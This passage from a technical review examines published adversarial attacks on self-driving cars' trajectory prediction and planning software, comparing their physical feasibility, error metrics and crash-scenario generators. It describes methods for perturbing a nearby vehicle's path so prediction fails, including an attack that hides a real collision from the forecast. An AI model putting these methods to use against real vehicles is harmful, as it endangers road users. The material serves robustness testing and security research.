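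The last figure is odd because the original limits that Zhang and colleagues list for nuScenes allow at most 2.6 m/s² along the path and 0.9 m/s² sideways, so no path within them could reach 6 m/s². Either the comparison included Apolloscape, where the limit is 9.9 m/s², or the new implementation was looser than the original. The comparison may therefore overstate the accelerations in the earlier attack's paths, at least on nuScenes.

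SA-Attack's low accelerations also result partly from its method. The driver uses one average speed, and the attack samples the finished path at equal intervals. If the intervals are equal in distance, as the description suggests, the rebuilt car keeps a constant speed between the two ends of the path, and only steering can produce acceleration there.

This matters when the recorded car was braking. Suppose it slowed steadily from 12 to 8 m/s over the 2.5 seconds, a mild deceleration of 1.6 m/s². The rebuilt car covers the same distance at a constant 10 m/s. In the next half second, the recorded car averages 7.6 m/s, so joining the two paths requires braking at 4.8 m/s², three times as hard as in the recording. Yin and colleagues don't say whether their acceleration measurements include the join.

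The constant speed could also raise the prediction error. The recorded car was moving at 8.8 m/s at the last observed moment, but the model receives a path with a steady speed of 10 m/s. Over six seconds, a forecast that continues at the higher speed differs by about 3 m on average from one that continues at the lower speed, even if the search found no damaging shape. Hiding a car's braking is a valid way to mislead a prediction model, but the resulting error would come from the constant speed and not from the shape of the path. Passing unperturbed paths through the same repair would show how much error the repair adds. Yin and colleagues do not report such a test. They also do not report the error that the reference path caused before its repair, so it is unknown how much making the path drivable weakened the attack.

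The results in *EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) are more reassuring about feasibility. The paper compared several attacks in 250 tests on Argoverse, which records ten positions a second. It measured how often a path broke physical limits and how often the attack succeeded against two prediction models, VectorNet and TNT.

| Attack | Physical violations, VectorNet | Success, VectorNet | Physical violations, TNT | Success, TNT |
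|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 62.4% | 49.6% | 14.8% | 11.6% |
| AdvDO | 0% | 47.2% | 0% | 15.6% |
| SA-Attack | 0% | 85.2% | 0% | 72.4% |
| EL-Attack | 0% | 89.2% | 0% | 87.6% |

Bai and colleagues were promoting their own attack, so they had no reason to favor SA-Attack. In their tests, its paths had a 0% violation rate, as expected for paths made from 0.2 m arcs, and it succeeded far more often than AdvDO. They also judged that 21.2% of SA-Attack's paths against VectorNet looked like dangerous driving, compared with 57.6% of AdvDO's. However, they don't list the physical limits used to calculate the violation rate, so 0% may mean only that the paths pass a fairly loose kinematic test.

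### A network that proposes paths

Fan, Wang and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks*, also repair the path after finding it, but they use a neural network to find it. Their system, Adv-GAN, is a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator proposes trajectories, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from recorded ones. The generator learns to produce paths that mislead the prediction model and that the discriminator classifies as ordinary driving.

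A path that passes the discriminator resembles real traffic, but a car may still be unable to drive it, because the network learns typical patterns rather than mechanical limits. Fan and colleagues therefore optimise the path with a vehicle model. According to Schumann and colleagues, an optimiser searches for the control inputs that make a kinematic bicycle model follow the proposed path as closely as possible.

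This repair should stay closer to the proposed path than pure pursuit does. The optimiser can work on the whole path at once and vary acceleration as well as curvature, while SA-Attack's pure pursuit only steers towards the next target. The bicycle model still does not account for tyre grip. Fan and colleagues tested Adv-GAN on three public datasets and found it more effective than an existing state-of-the-art attack.

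Both repairs change the path after the search has finished, which may reduce the error. AdvDO avoids this problem by searching only drivable paths, but Yin and colleagues wanted to escape that restriction. A compromise would be to run a short search after each repair.

EL-Attack also generates its paths with a network, but Bai and colleagues add no vehicle model afterwards. Instead, they train the network to keep its internal representation of a path similar to those of real paths. The 0% violation rate suggests that this can work, at least under their undisclosed limits. Training still provides less assurance than a hard bound, especially for a vehicle or road unlike those in the training data.

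### Walking along a boundary

Li and colleagues go further and drop physical limits from the attack's calculation. They argue that fixed limits split the search space into regions where optimisers get trapped, and that one set of limits can't suit both a motorway and a city junction. They think an attack that stays close enough to the original path will be physically plausible without explicit limits.

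DTP-Attack looks for the smallest change to the path that causes a chosen error, whereas the other attacks limit how far the path may move and look for the largest error. The attacker chooses a goal, such as making the forecast veer at least 2 m to one side, which suggests a lane change, or fall at least 3 m too far forward or back. An attack on general accuracy uses a threshold for ADE or FDE instead. For each candidate path, the attack then checks only whether the forecast passes the threshold.

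The search method comes from image recognition. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced it as the Boundary Attack, for systems that reveal only their final decision, and gave self-driving cars as an example. The attack starts from an image so heavily altered that the classifier gets it wrong, then reduces the change while checking that the classifier still gets it wrong. For trajectories, the walk works like this:

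1. Try random paths until one passes the threshold.
2. Move it straight towards the original path until it is close to the boundary between yes and no.
3. Take a random sideways step, which keeps the path about as far from the original as before. If the answer becomes no, shrink the step and try again.
4. Take a step straight towards the original, and shrink that step too if the answer becomes no.
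5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the forward step is almost zero.

For nuScenes, the search treats the four observed positions as a single point in eight-dimensional space, with one dimension for each coordinate. If the current path is 1 m from the original in that space, a 0.1 m step sideways, at a right angle to the line between them, increases the distance to √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005 m. A 0.1 m step forward, toward the original, then reduces it to about 0.905 m. The search takes sideways steps because the boundary may be closer to the original in another direction.

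In one example, the random starting path's error relative to the original was 9.48 m, which fell to 4.74 m after one query to the model, 1.20 m after 24 queries and 0.29 m after 2,007. That final query count is about twice the stated budget of 1,000 per scenario, but most of the improvement usually comes within the first 300 queries.

This search is easy to run because it needs neither gradients nor a vehicle model. But DTP-Attack has to rely on closeness to the original trajectory for feasibility as well as to avoid attention. The image attack needs closeness to the original image only to avoid attention, since an altered image is still an image.

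### Success rates and thresholds

Li and colleagues used the same models and datasets as the SA-Attack study, again with 100 scenarios from each dataset. The table compares ADE in metres and also gives DTP-Attack's success rate at faking a manoeuvre.

| Model and dataset | ADE, no attack | ADE, SA-Attack | ADE, DTP-Attack | DTP-Attack's success at faking a manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 4.34 | 7.43 | 8.27 | 81% |
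| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 1.66 | 3.93 | 4.68 | 76% |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 3.84 | 7.31 | 8.15 | 78% |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 1.00 | 4.28 | 4.23 | 80% |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 1.99 | 5.34 | 4.05 | 41% |

The false manoeuvres succeeded in 41% to 81% of scenarios. The average deviations were between 2.01 and 2.33 m sideways and between 3.01 and 3.21 m along the road, just above the thresholds of 2 and 3 m. They are this close because the method keeps moving towards the original path until the deviation is about to drop below the threshold, although Li and colleagues present the closeness as precise control over the forecast. The success rate and the size of the perturbation are therefore better measures of the model's weakness than the deviation.

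The ADE figures also depend on the chosen thresholds, 7.5 m for nuScenes and 3.5 m for Apolloscape. DTP-Attack's average exceeds the threshold in the first four rows, but it is only 4.05 m for Trajectron++ with a map, so many of those attempts must have failed. If each failure left the ADE at its ordinary 1.99 m and each success just reached 7.5 m, about 37% of attempts succeeded, which is close to the 41% for false manoeuvres. The map seems to protect against this attack, probably because it shows where the lane goes. However, SA-Attack, which can use the model's gradients, still raised the error to 5.34 m.

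To support their argument about physical limits, Li and colleagues compared DTP-Attack with the particle swarm optimisation that Zhang and colleagues used as their black-box method, and with a simple black-box attack designed for images. They kept both methods within the perturbation size that DTP-Attack found, to make the comparison fair. DTP-Attack did better on every measure. This shows that the boundary walk is an effective search in that space, but it doesn't isolate the effect of physical limits, which would require running the same boundary walk with and without them.

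### Closeness at two positions a second

DTP-Attack counts an attack as successful only if the forecast passes the threshold and the path meets the physical constraints of SA-Attack's vehicle model. The success rates of 41% to 81% therefore don't show how often closeness alone is enough.

Li and colleagues don't report what share of the misleading paths failed the physical check. If closeness guarantees plausibility, that share should be near zero. Their success rates do limit how many scenarios the check could have eliminated. In the four settings without a map, at least 76% of scenarios produced a path that misled the model and passed the check, so the check can have eliminated at most 24%. With a map, it could have eliminated as many as 59%, though many of those scenarios probably failed because no path reached the threshold.

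This is some evidence that nearby paths usually pass, but its strength depends on how strict the check was. SA-Attack's vehicle model builds paths rather than checking existing ones, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they turned it into a pass-or-fail test. They also don't say whether the ADE averages include paths that failed the test.

Searching for a path close to the original does not by itself favor smooth paths. Moving all four observed positions 0.3 m to the left changes the path by exactly the same distance as moving them alternately 0.3 m left and right, so the boundary walk ranks the two equally if both mislead the model.

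Both datasets list positions half a second apart, which limits the acceleration that such a zigzag needs. Li and colleagues give the perturbations as a mean squared error of 0.12 to 0.45 m, although a squared error should be in square metres. If these figures are typical distances, the worst zigzags need 1.9 to 7.2 m/s². If they are squared distances, the typical shifts are 0.35 to 0.67 m and the worst zigzags need 5.5 to 10.7 m/s². The top of that range is slightly more than dry tyres can hold. Random shifts need only about 60% of these accelerations. Most DTP-Attack paths are therefore probably within a car's grip on a dry road, though some would involve hard braking or swerving, and a single position could have moved much further than the average.

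At ten positions a second, the same shifts would need 25 times as much acceleration as at two. This fits the results of Schumann and colleagues, who found average accelerations above 30 m/s² for average shifts of 0.12 to 0.20 m. Li and colleagues report no tests on data with more than two positions a second. Apollo's prediction network takes in ten, so an attack on similar software couldn't rely on small shifts to keep its paths drivable.

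Measuring distance differently might solve this while keeping the yes-or-no search. The boundary walk could change acceleration and curvature, as AdvDO does, and keep them close to their recorded values. By this measure, a rapid zigzag would be far from the original path because it requires large changes in steering. A slow drift would still count as close, so the attacker would also have to limit the drift in position.

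## Keeping the attacker's next manoeuvre possible: the 2025 study from Delft

Limits on acceleration and steering make the observed part of a path drivable, but the attack may still leave the vehicle unable to make the manoeuvre that follows in the recording. A forecast that differs from the recording may then be correct. In 2025 Schumann and colleagues at Delft University of Technology therefore computed the vehicle's future path together with its past and kept both close to the recording. Their attack caused only a small fraction of the prediction error that attacks on positions had caused. However, most of the vehicles in their test were standing at a junction, which changes what several of the results mean.

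### A turn the car can no longer make

Suppose the attacking vehicle approaches a junction at 5 m/s and is about to turn left across the ego vehicle's path, on a curve of 10 m radius. During the last 1.1 s before the turn, the attack adds a slight curve to the right, with a curvature of 0.05 per metre, which any car can drive. When the prediction model makes its forecast, the vehicle is 0.8 m to the right of its recorded position and points 16 degrees further right, away from the turn.

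To make the turn after all, the driver has to steer harder than the recorded driver did. Even on a curve 50% tighter than the recorded one, the vehicle is still more than a metre outside the recorded turn 1.2 s later. If the driver goes straight on instead, a model that predicted this was right, but comparing its forecast with the recorded left turn would give it an ADE of 2.4 m.

Two earlier methods avoid the problem by returning the vehicle to its recorded path. AdvDO's Opt-end version fixes the last observed state at its recorded value, and SA-Attack ends its path at the first recorded future position. The Delft attack is less restrictive because it lets the vehicle follow a new future path within a corridor around the recorded one.

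### Altering the past and the future together

The attack first runs a kinematic bicycle model backwards over the whole recording, which gives an acceleration and a curvature for every step of the observed history and the future path. It then repeats four steps for 100 rounds:

1. Add the current perturbation to these control inputs and run the vehicle model forwards, to get an altered history and an altered future.
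2. Give the altered history, but not the altered future, to the prediction model.
3. Add up the loss, which is the negative of the prediction error plus a penalty for straying from the recording in either part.
4. Take a gradient step on all the inputs, and reset any input that has passed a bound.

The attack can change the acceleration input by at most 2 m/s² and the curvature input by at most 0.05 per metre. The resulting acceleration must also stay within the dataset's range, and the resulting curvature can't exceed 0.2 per metre. If the recorded driver is already turning at 0.18 per metre, for example, the attack can tighten the turn by only 0.02. The vehicle model also allows reversing, so the attack can make a waiting car roll backwards.

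Bounds on the inputs don't limit how far the vehicle drifts, because small changes add up. The penalty does this with a logarithmic barrier. For a position at distance d from the recording, in metres, it is

−ln(0.9 − d)

This is 0.11 when the vehicle is on the recorded path, 0.80 at 0.45 m and 2.30 at 0.8 m, and it grows without bound as d approaches 0.9 m. If a gradient step would carry the path past 0.9 m, the attack halves the step until the path stays within that distance. The 0.9 m limit keeps the car inside its 3.5 m lane.

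In the history, the distance d is normally measured to the recorded position at the same moment. In the future, it is the shortest distance to the recorded path, regardless of timing, so the vehicle may reach a point early or late but may not stray sideways. This suits the purpose because starting a left turn half a second late doesn't change the manoeuvre.

### Sixteen drivers at one junction

The recordings come from a driving simulator in which sixteen people turned left at a junction, either in front of an oncoming vehicle or after it had passed. The oncoming vehicle always went straight at a constant speed, and the study treats it as the ego vehicle. Schumann and colleagues attacked one prediction model, Trajectron++. They trained it on both these recordings and nuScenes, because a model trained only on this junction would learn to predict only turning and waiting.

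The model received 12 positions, 0.1 s apart, and predicted the next 12, so each forecast covered only 1.2 s. The researchers timed the forecast for the last moment at which the ego vehicle could still stop before the junction, when an error is especially dangerous.

The published study describes its 1,024 samples as left turns. But according to Jeroen Hagenus's master's thesis, from which the study grew, only 53 samples contained a left turn after the selection of critical moments, and in the other 973 the driver was standing still. (The thesis doesn't explain why these add up to 1,026 rather than 1,024.) Some of the 973 may still have been rolling to a stop, because the unaltered histories have an average acceleration of 0.5 m/s². Even so, waiting vehicles seem to make up about 95% of the test.

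This explains why the attack on control inputs changed the accelerations a lot and the curvatures hardly at all, a result the thesis describes as interesting. Turning the steering wheel of a standing car doesn't move it, so an attacker can only usefully make the car creep forwards or backwards.

### What feasibility costs

The table gives averages over all samples for attacks that tried to maximise ADE. "Search attack" is the study's name for the 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues.

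| Attack | ADE | Largest shift in the history | Acceleration | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | none | 0.5 m/s² | 0.006 per metre |
| Positions, no vehicle limits | 4.045 m | 0.77 m | 53.4 m/s² | 20.9 per metre |
| Search attack | 3.073 m | 0.71 m | 49.4 m/s² | 20.1 per metre |
| Control inputs | 1.030 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.006 per metre |
| Control inputs, future constrained | 0.250 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.005 per metre |

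Both attacks on positions required average accelerations above 30 m/s² whatever the goal, and average curvatures of 18 to 29 per metre, or turning radii of about 3 to 6 cm. No car can accelerate that hard or turn that tightly. Restricting the attack to control inputs removed about three quarters of the error it had added, and constraining the future motion as well removed almost all the rest.

A model that works correctly could produce the 4 m error if it received a physically impossible observation. According to the thesis, attacks on positions mostly move the last few observed points. If a standing car's last position jumps forward by 0.77 m in 0.1 s, the car appears to be moving at 7.7 m/s. A forecast that continues at this speed for 1.2 s has an ADE of 5.8 m if the car actually stays still.

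Much of the error under the attack on control inputs may have a similar explanation. A waiting car that accelerates at 1.36 m/s² throughout the observed history ends up 0.9 m ahead of its recorded position, moving at 1.5 m/s. If the model correctly predicts that the car will keep rolling, the ADE is about 1.9 m, because the recorded car never moved. The measured average of 1.03 m is well below this, so it doesn't by itself demonstrate any weakness in the model. The constraint on the future was meant to remove this fault.

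The last row of the table is therefore the most meaningful, but even its ADE doesn't measure only the model's mistakes. The attack computes an altered future that the vehicle could drive, yet the study measures ADE against the recorded future. The attack raised ADE by 0.135 m, and the altered vehicle is up to 0.15 m from its recorded position on average, so a forecast that followed the altered vehicle perfectly could have an error of that size. The study doesn't report a comparison of the forecasts with the altered futures, which would show how much of the increase comes from the model's mistakes.

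The figure of 0.250 m underestimates what the attack could have achieved. Schumann and colleagues also ran it under the same constraints to maximise FDE, the error at the last step, and this produced an ADE of 0.581 m, more than twice what they got by maximising ADE itself. The search for the highest ADE must therefore have stopped well short of the worst path.

The barrier is a likely reason, because it penalises even a shift of a few centimetres, and constraining the future adds a second, similar penalty. The error at the last step is usually larger than the average error, so it can outweigh these penalties for longer. The study's own limits allowed larger shifts. A waiting car could creep 0.6 m forwards during the observed history, reach 1 m/s, and still brake to a stop within 0.9 m of where it stood. The average largest shift was a quarter of that.

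So requiring feasibility could weaken an attack by more or by less than the measured amount. As measured, a drivable attack that keeps the next manoeuvre possible adds 3% as much error as an attack on positions, or 12% as much if both aim at the last step. These percentages apply to mostly stationary cars and a very short forecast. Over the six seconds usual with nuScenes, a small change in speed has five times as long to grow into an error.

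The constraint on the future also depends on the vehicle model. In the thesis, Hagenus applied the same constraint to the attack on positions, and the ADE stayed at about 4.1 m. That attack does not link one position to the next, so the optimiser left the future positions unchanged and joined the distorted history directly to them. The future path was normal, but no car could have reached it from the distorted history.

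A larger prediction error did not make the forecast more likely to show a collision with the ego vehicle. Without an attack, 1.5% of the sampled forecasts had the attacking vehicle hitting the ego vehicle. The attack on positions reduced this share to 0.7% while raising ADE to 4 m, whereas the constrained attack raised the share to 2.1%. Schumann and colleagues explain that a large error can push the predicted turn so wide that it misses the ego vehicle. Even attacks designed to make the model predict a false collision reached only about 2%, so the study offers little evidence that an attacker could make a car brake unnecessarily at this junction.

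### Why the search attack looked so much worse than before

The AdvDO and Delft results for the search attack conflict less than they seem to. In the AdvDO experiments, Cao and colleagues found that only 9% to 14% of the attack's paths broke their curvature limit, or up to 19% when they weighted the errors by their effect on the ego vehicle's plan. In the Delft test, the same attack needed an acceleration of five times gravity on average.

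Most of the difference in acceleration comes from the time between positions, which is a tenth of a second in the Delft recordings and half a second in the nuScenes data that Cao and colleagues used. At half-second spacing, the search attack's 49.4 m/s² would be 2.0 m/s², which is ordinary for a car.

The studies also measured different things. Cao and colleagues measured the share of paths that broke a curvature limit, and didn't count excessive accelerations. Schumann and colleagues averaged acceleration and curvature over all steps and paths. An average can't be converted into a share. For example, if one path in ten had a curvature of 200 per metre and the others were straight, the average would be 20 per metre and the violation rate 10%.

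The waiting cars also inflate the average curvature, because the computed value is unreliable when a car barely moves. If an attack makes a waiting car's positions jitter in steps of 4 cm, each at 45 degrees to the last, the curvature is about 20 per metre, the same as the average in the study. That value is a poor measure of how sharply the attack would make a moving car turn.

Schumann and colleagues mainly blame the limits. The simulator recordings include several crashes, whose extreme accelerations widen the search attack's range of three standard deviations. This must be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. To permit an average of 49 m/s², the standard deviation would have to be at least about 16 m/s². A simulated crash that stops a car from 10 m/s within a single step counts as 100 m/s², and such readings would have to make up almost 3% of the data to produce that standard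 deviation. A few crashes in over a thousand recordings are unlikely to supply that many. The study doesn't list the limits it calculated, so the cause remains uncertain.

The original check by Zhang and colleagues also covered the next three recorded positions, which should have ruled out a path that jumped away at the last moment and then snapped back. Neither the study nor the thesis mentions this check in the retest. The table gives accelerations only for the observed history, so it leaves out the snap back to the recorded future, which would make the paths even harder to drive.

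The retest is good evidence that limits based on dataset statistics can fail badly on a new dataset. It doesn't show that the paths Zhang and colleagues published in 2022 required an acceleration of five times gravity.

### Hiding a real collision

Most attacks try to make the ego vehicle expect a danger that isn't there. Schumann and colleagues also designed the reverse, which they call a false negative collision attack. In this attack, the attacking vehicle is going to hit the ego vehicle, but the attack tries to keep the forecast looking safe.

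The loss has two main parts. One is the smallest distance between the altered future path and the ego vehicle's path, which the attack reduces until the vehicles collide. The other is the difference between the model's forecasts for the altered and original histories, which the attack keeps small. Because the attack compares against the model's original forecast rather than the recorded future, it doesn't have to correct the model's ordinary errors. The altered future no longer has to stay near the recorded path, because the attacker wants a different manoeuvre.

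With control inputs, 72% of the altered paths ended in a collision, while the forecast barely changed. Its ADE against the recorded future was 0.123 m, compared with 0.115 m without an attack. The collisions came within the 1.2 s covered by the forecast, when the ego vehicle could barely have stopped even with a correct warning. Schumann and colleagues consider this attack far more severe than one that causes needless braking, which is true of its consequences.

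The attack is less convincing as evidence of a weak prediction model. It shifted the observed history by at most 7 cm on average, and nearly all of the change came after the forecast. Until then, the vehicle behaved almost exactly like one that was going to wait or turn safely, so no model that uses only past motion, however robust, could reliably tell the two apart. The study doesn't include a useful control, which would be to leave the history unaltered and optimise only the future. If the collision rate stayed near 72%, the attack's success would not depend on misleading the model.

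An attacker who is willing to crash also doesn't need an optimiser, since anyone can wait at a junction and pull out at the last second. The result is more useful to the planner's designers, because a single likely forecast is not enough when another drivable path leads to a collision within a second. A cautious planner would keep some margin against that path too.

The collision rate is puzzling. At most 53 samples contained a turn, so over 90% of the collisions must have involved vehicles that the thesis describes as standing still. Under the study's limits, a car that starts from rest can move only about 1.5 m in 1.2 s. Either these cars stood almost in the ego vehicle's path, or many of them were still moving. The study reports no distances that would show which is true.

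The attacks on positions had nearly the same success rate, 74% without vehicle limits and 71% for the search attack, but their collisions are less meaningful. In an example from the thesis, the attack without vehicle limits moved only one future position onto the ego vehicle's path, as if the car had jumped across the junction and back. The search attack didn't change the future path in that example. Only the attack on control inputs produced a continuous path into the ego vehicle.

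### The curvature limits at higher speeds

The study's fixed curvature limits do not account for tyre grip. On a dry road, a curve of 0.2 per metre exceeds the available grip above about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. The permitted change of 0.05 per metre exceeds the grip limit above 14 m/s, or 50 km/h, even if the recorded car was driving straight.

This probably mattered little for the cars waiting at the junction, because a waiting car needs no sideways grip. The effect on the turning cars is less certain. If the 53 left turns accounted for all of the average curvature of 0.006 per metre, their average would be about 0.12 per metre, a radius of roughly 8 m. That is a normal left turn at 5 m/s, but at 10 m/s it would need more grip than the tyres can provide.

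The question matters more when someone applies the same attack to faster traffic. A car on a roundabout with a 20 m radius already follows a path with a curvature of 0.05 per metre. If the attack doubles this curvature at 8 m/s, the car needs 6.4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is possible on dry asphalt but not on a wet road with half the grip. Replacing the fixed limit with one that falls with the square of the speed would be a small change to the code.

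The absolute limits on acceleration may allow far more than any car can do, because the dataset contains crashes. The relative limit of 2 m/s² compensates for this in most cases. Schumann and colleagues suggest taking the absolute limits from a percentile of the data instead, which would leave out the crashes.

### Roundabouts and other models

The study tested one model and one manoeuvre in a simulator, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about trajectory prediction. In two further papers, the Delft group has since applied the attack to real traffic on German roundabouts, where the attacking vehicle is about to enter in front of the ego vehicle. The original study appeared in 2026 in the *ACM Journal on Autonomous Transportation Systems*, with "via Future State Perturbation" added to its title.

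In the 2026 paper on randomised smoothing, Schumann and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and a second model, ADAPT, with three limits on the shift. The table gives the ADE in metres without a defence.

| Model and recordings | No attack | Shifts up to 0.25 m | Up to 0.5 m | Up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, simulator junction | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 2.06 |
| ADAPT, simulator junction | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.26 | 2.95 |
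| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 4.99 | 5.56 | 6.34 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The effect of a drivable attack evidently depends on the model and the traffic. On the roundabouts, the largest attack multiplied Trajectron++'s error by more than 50 but raised ADAPT's by only 39%. Trajectron++ was the more accurate of the two in ordinary traffic, so ordinary accuracy did not predict robustness here. At the simulator junction, Trajectron++ reached an ADE of 2.06 m under attack with a limit of 1 m, eight times the 0.250 m in the 2025 study, which had a limit of 0.9 m. Its error without an attack was also four times as high, so the two set-ups must differ in other ways. The 2025 measurement of how much requiring feasibility weakens an attack therefore cannot be assumed to hold in other tests.

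Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) used *STEP*, a software platform for comparing prediction models, to attack ADAPT and two other models, AutoBot and Wayformer, on the roundabout data. They measured the ADE of the best of six forecasts. When trained on roundabouts, ADAPT again held up well. Its error rose from 1.74 to 2.32 m under the largest attack, while AutoBot's rose from 1.65 to about 14.5 m.

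AutoBot's error was the same to within 2 cm whether the attack targeted AutoBot, ADAPT or Wayformer, and whether it could shift the vehicle by 25 cm or by a metre. For technical reasons, the researchers couldn't directly attack a fourth model, FJMP, but its error rose from 2.0 m to about 12.6 m under every attack computed against the others. They conclude that an attacker may not need access to the model in the car, because a path computed against a similar model could work just as well.

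That may be true, but the pattern suggests another explanation. An attack that exploits a particular model's weakness should work best on that model and get stronger with more room. If the error depends on neither the targeted model nor the room allowed, it probably comes from something all the altered paths share, perhaps the smoothing applied to each one as part of the attack. The researchers suggest that this smoothing may be why ADAPT sometimes became slightly more accurate on paths meant to mislead another model. If smoothing can help one model, it may cause large errors in others trained on unsmoothed recordings. It could also explain the jump in Trajectron++'s error on roundabouts, most of which appears at the smallest shift. Running the recorded paths through the same processing with no perturbation would show how much of the error comes from the perturbation itself.

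## Generating crash scenarios for testing, from AdvSim to 2026

An attack can cause a large prediction error and still do no harm, as the Delft results showed. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe, developers therefore often test its complete driving software. They change how a nearby vehicle moves in a recorded or simulated scene, run the software on the result, and look for collisions. The attacking vehicle represents a bad driver as much as a criminal. Its path still has to be drivable, but a tester also needs to know whether the self-driving car could have avoided the crash. The generators published in 2026 mostly check whether the crash was avoidable, and only one of the four discussed below comes with measurements of whether a real car could drive the attacker's path.

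### Staging danger for a complete driving system

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) attacks complete driving systems that use lidar, a laser scanner. The method sets the attacking vehicle's acceleration and the rate at which its curvature changes at each time step, and a kinematic bicycle model computes the path. It can also alter the vehicle's starting position, heading and speed. Acceleration and braking stay within 2 m/s², lateral acceleration within 3 m/s² and curvature within 0.2 per metre. If the vehicle reaches both acceleration limits at once, the tyres must supply 3.6 m/s², which is possible on a wet road. AdvSim's trajectories are therefore more likely to be dynamically feasible than those of the later AdvDO and SA-Attack, which don't limit lateral acceleration.

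Later papers seem to have changed the meaning of another limit they borrowed from AdvSim. AdvSim allows the curvature to change by at most 0.05 per metre in each unit of time, which restricts how fast the driver can turn the wheel. Schumann and colleagues use the same figure to limit how far the curvature can differ from the recorded curvature, regardless of how fast the driver would have to steer.

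Before searching, the method draws 200,000 random paths for the attacking vehicle. It discards any path that leaves the road, hits another vehicle, or hits the ego vehicle on the course its human driver took in the recording. If fewer than 100 paths remain, it tries a different attacking vehicle. During the search, the method replaces each proposed path with the nearest remaining path.

The driving software receives raw lidar points, so a simulator has to edit them to match the altered scene. It deletes the vehicle's points at its old position, fills the gap with simulated background, adds points at the new position, and removes any points the vehicle now blocks. An attack on the prediction model alone would miss the effects of occlusion. In one published scene, the ego vehicle hits two hidden pedestrians at a crossroads.

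AdvSim treats the driving software as a black box, so it has no gradients to follow. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose what to try next. With 75 runs of the software per scene, this search made one driving system crash in 28.5% of scenes. A genetic algorithm, which creates new perturbations from the best earlier ones, reached 23.3% with 1,600 runs.

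Wang and colleagues tested four driving systems on 409 recorded scenes. Each system made a five-second plan from one second of lidar data and followed it without replanning.

| Driving system | Collisions, original scenes | Collisions, AdvSim scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The average crash rate rose from 13.9% to 32.8%, an increase of 136%. (The paper's text gives the increase as over 200%, which doesn't match its table.) The systems crashed often even in the original scenes, probably because they couldn't replan and the other vehicles didn't react to them, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

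NMP's collision rate nearly tripled, but the average error of its forecasts five seconds ahead grew only from 2.80 to 3.21 m. Wrong forecasts therefore don't seem to explain most of the increase, although the average covers all the vehicles in view and could hide a large error for the attacking vehicle. A simpler explanation is that the altered traffic was harder to drive through.

Wang and colleagues also retrained P3 on AdvSim scenes, which cut its collision rate from 32.0% to 17.7% in such scenes and from 8.5% to 7.3% in the original ones. They used the recorded human drive as the correct answer throughout, because AdvSim never allows the attacking vehicle to hit the recorded car. This guarantees that a collision-free answer exists, but it also means the ego vehicle never needs to take evasive action, since it can always do what the human did. AdvSim leaves out any cut-in that would have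 hit the recorded car, even if a driver could easily have avoided it by braking.

### Drivable and avoidable

Papers on crash scenarios use "feasible" for two properties, and a scenario can have either without the other. A path is drivable if the attacking vehicle could follow it, and a crash is avoidable if the ego vehicle could have prevented it.

A trajectory that a real vehicle could drive can still make a crash unavoidable. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with a barrier on its right. The attacking vehicle is 12 m ahead in the lane to the left, travelling at 10 m/s, when it swerves right with a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². Any car can do this, even on a wet road. If the ego vehicle starts braking 0.75 s later, the gap has shrunk to 4.5 m. Even braking at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle would close another 6.25 m before slowing to the other car's speed, so it hits the car.

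Suppose the attacking vehicle is 60 m ahead and jumps a whole lane to the right within a tenth of a second. No car can do that, but the ego vehicle has plenty of room to slow down gently. If the ego vehicle crashes anyway, the impossible move has exposed a fault in its software.

An attacker needs only a drivable path, because an unavoidable crash does as much damage as an avoidable one. A tester also needs a drivable path, since undrivable scenes won't occur on the road. But the tester needs the crash to be avoidable too, because an unavoidable crash doesn't show whether the driver is good or bad.

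### Choosing a driver to judge by

Whether a crash was avoidable depends on who is driving, so a scenario generator needs a standard of good driving. CARS, a system by Xiao and colleagues, uses a regulator's idea of a careful driver as its reference driver. It generates a crash, then replays it with the attacking vehicle's path unchanged and the reference driver in place of the tested software. If the reference driver avoids the crash, CARS attributes it to the software.

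The reference driver comes from the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. It reacts after 0.75 s, then gradually increases its braking to at most 6 m/s². It stays on the ego vehicle's original path. A driver who could also steer might avoid more crashes, so the attributed share is a lower bound on the avoidable share.

CARS produced 408 crashes from nuScenes scenes, and its main reference driver avoided 88.7% of them. A Japanese model of a careful driver avoided 79.7%, and a model based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal safe-distance rules, avoided 97.1%. All three avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none avoided 2.2%. Some but not all of the models avoided the remaining quarter, so responsibility for those crashes depends on which model the tester picks. On German roundabouts, the main reference driver avoided only 57.5%, since braking alone resolves fewer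 conflicts there.

Comfortable braking was enough in more than a third of the crashes that this driver avoided. The tested planner probably did not drive very well, and a better planner might have avoided these crashes too.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, use a far more capable driver to judge whether a scene is solvable. Their system, AlignADV, trains driving software on generated dangerous scenes. They want to remove the hopeless ones, because software that keeps crashing whatever it does learns little, or learns to be too cautious. An expert driver, built from hand-written rules, attempts each scene knowing where every other vehicle will be. It brakes for threats ahead or to the side, and accelerates away from threats behind if the road is clear. A scene counts as solvable if the expert completes at least 85% of the route without a collision.

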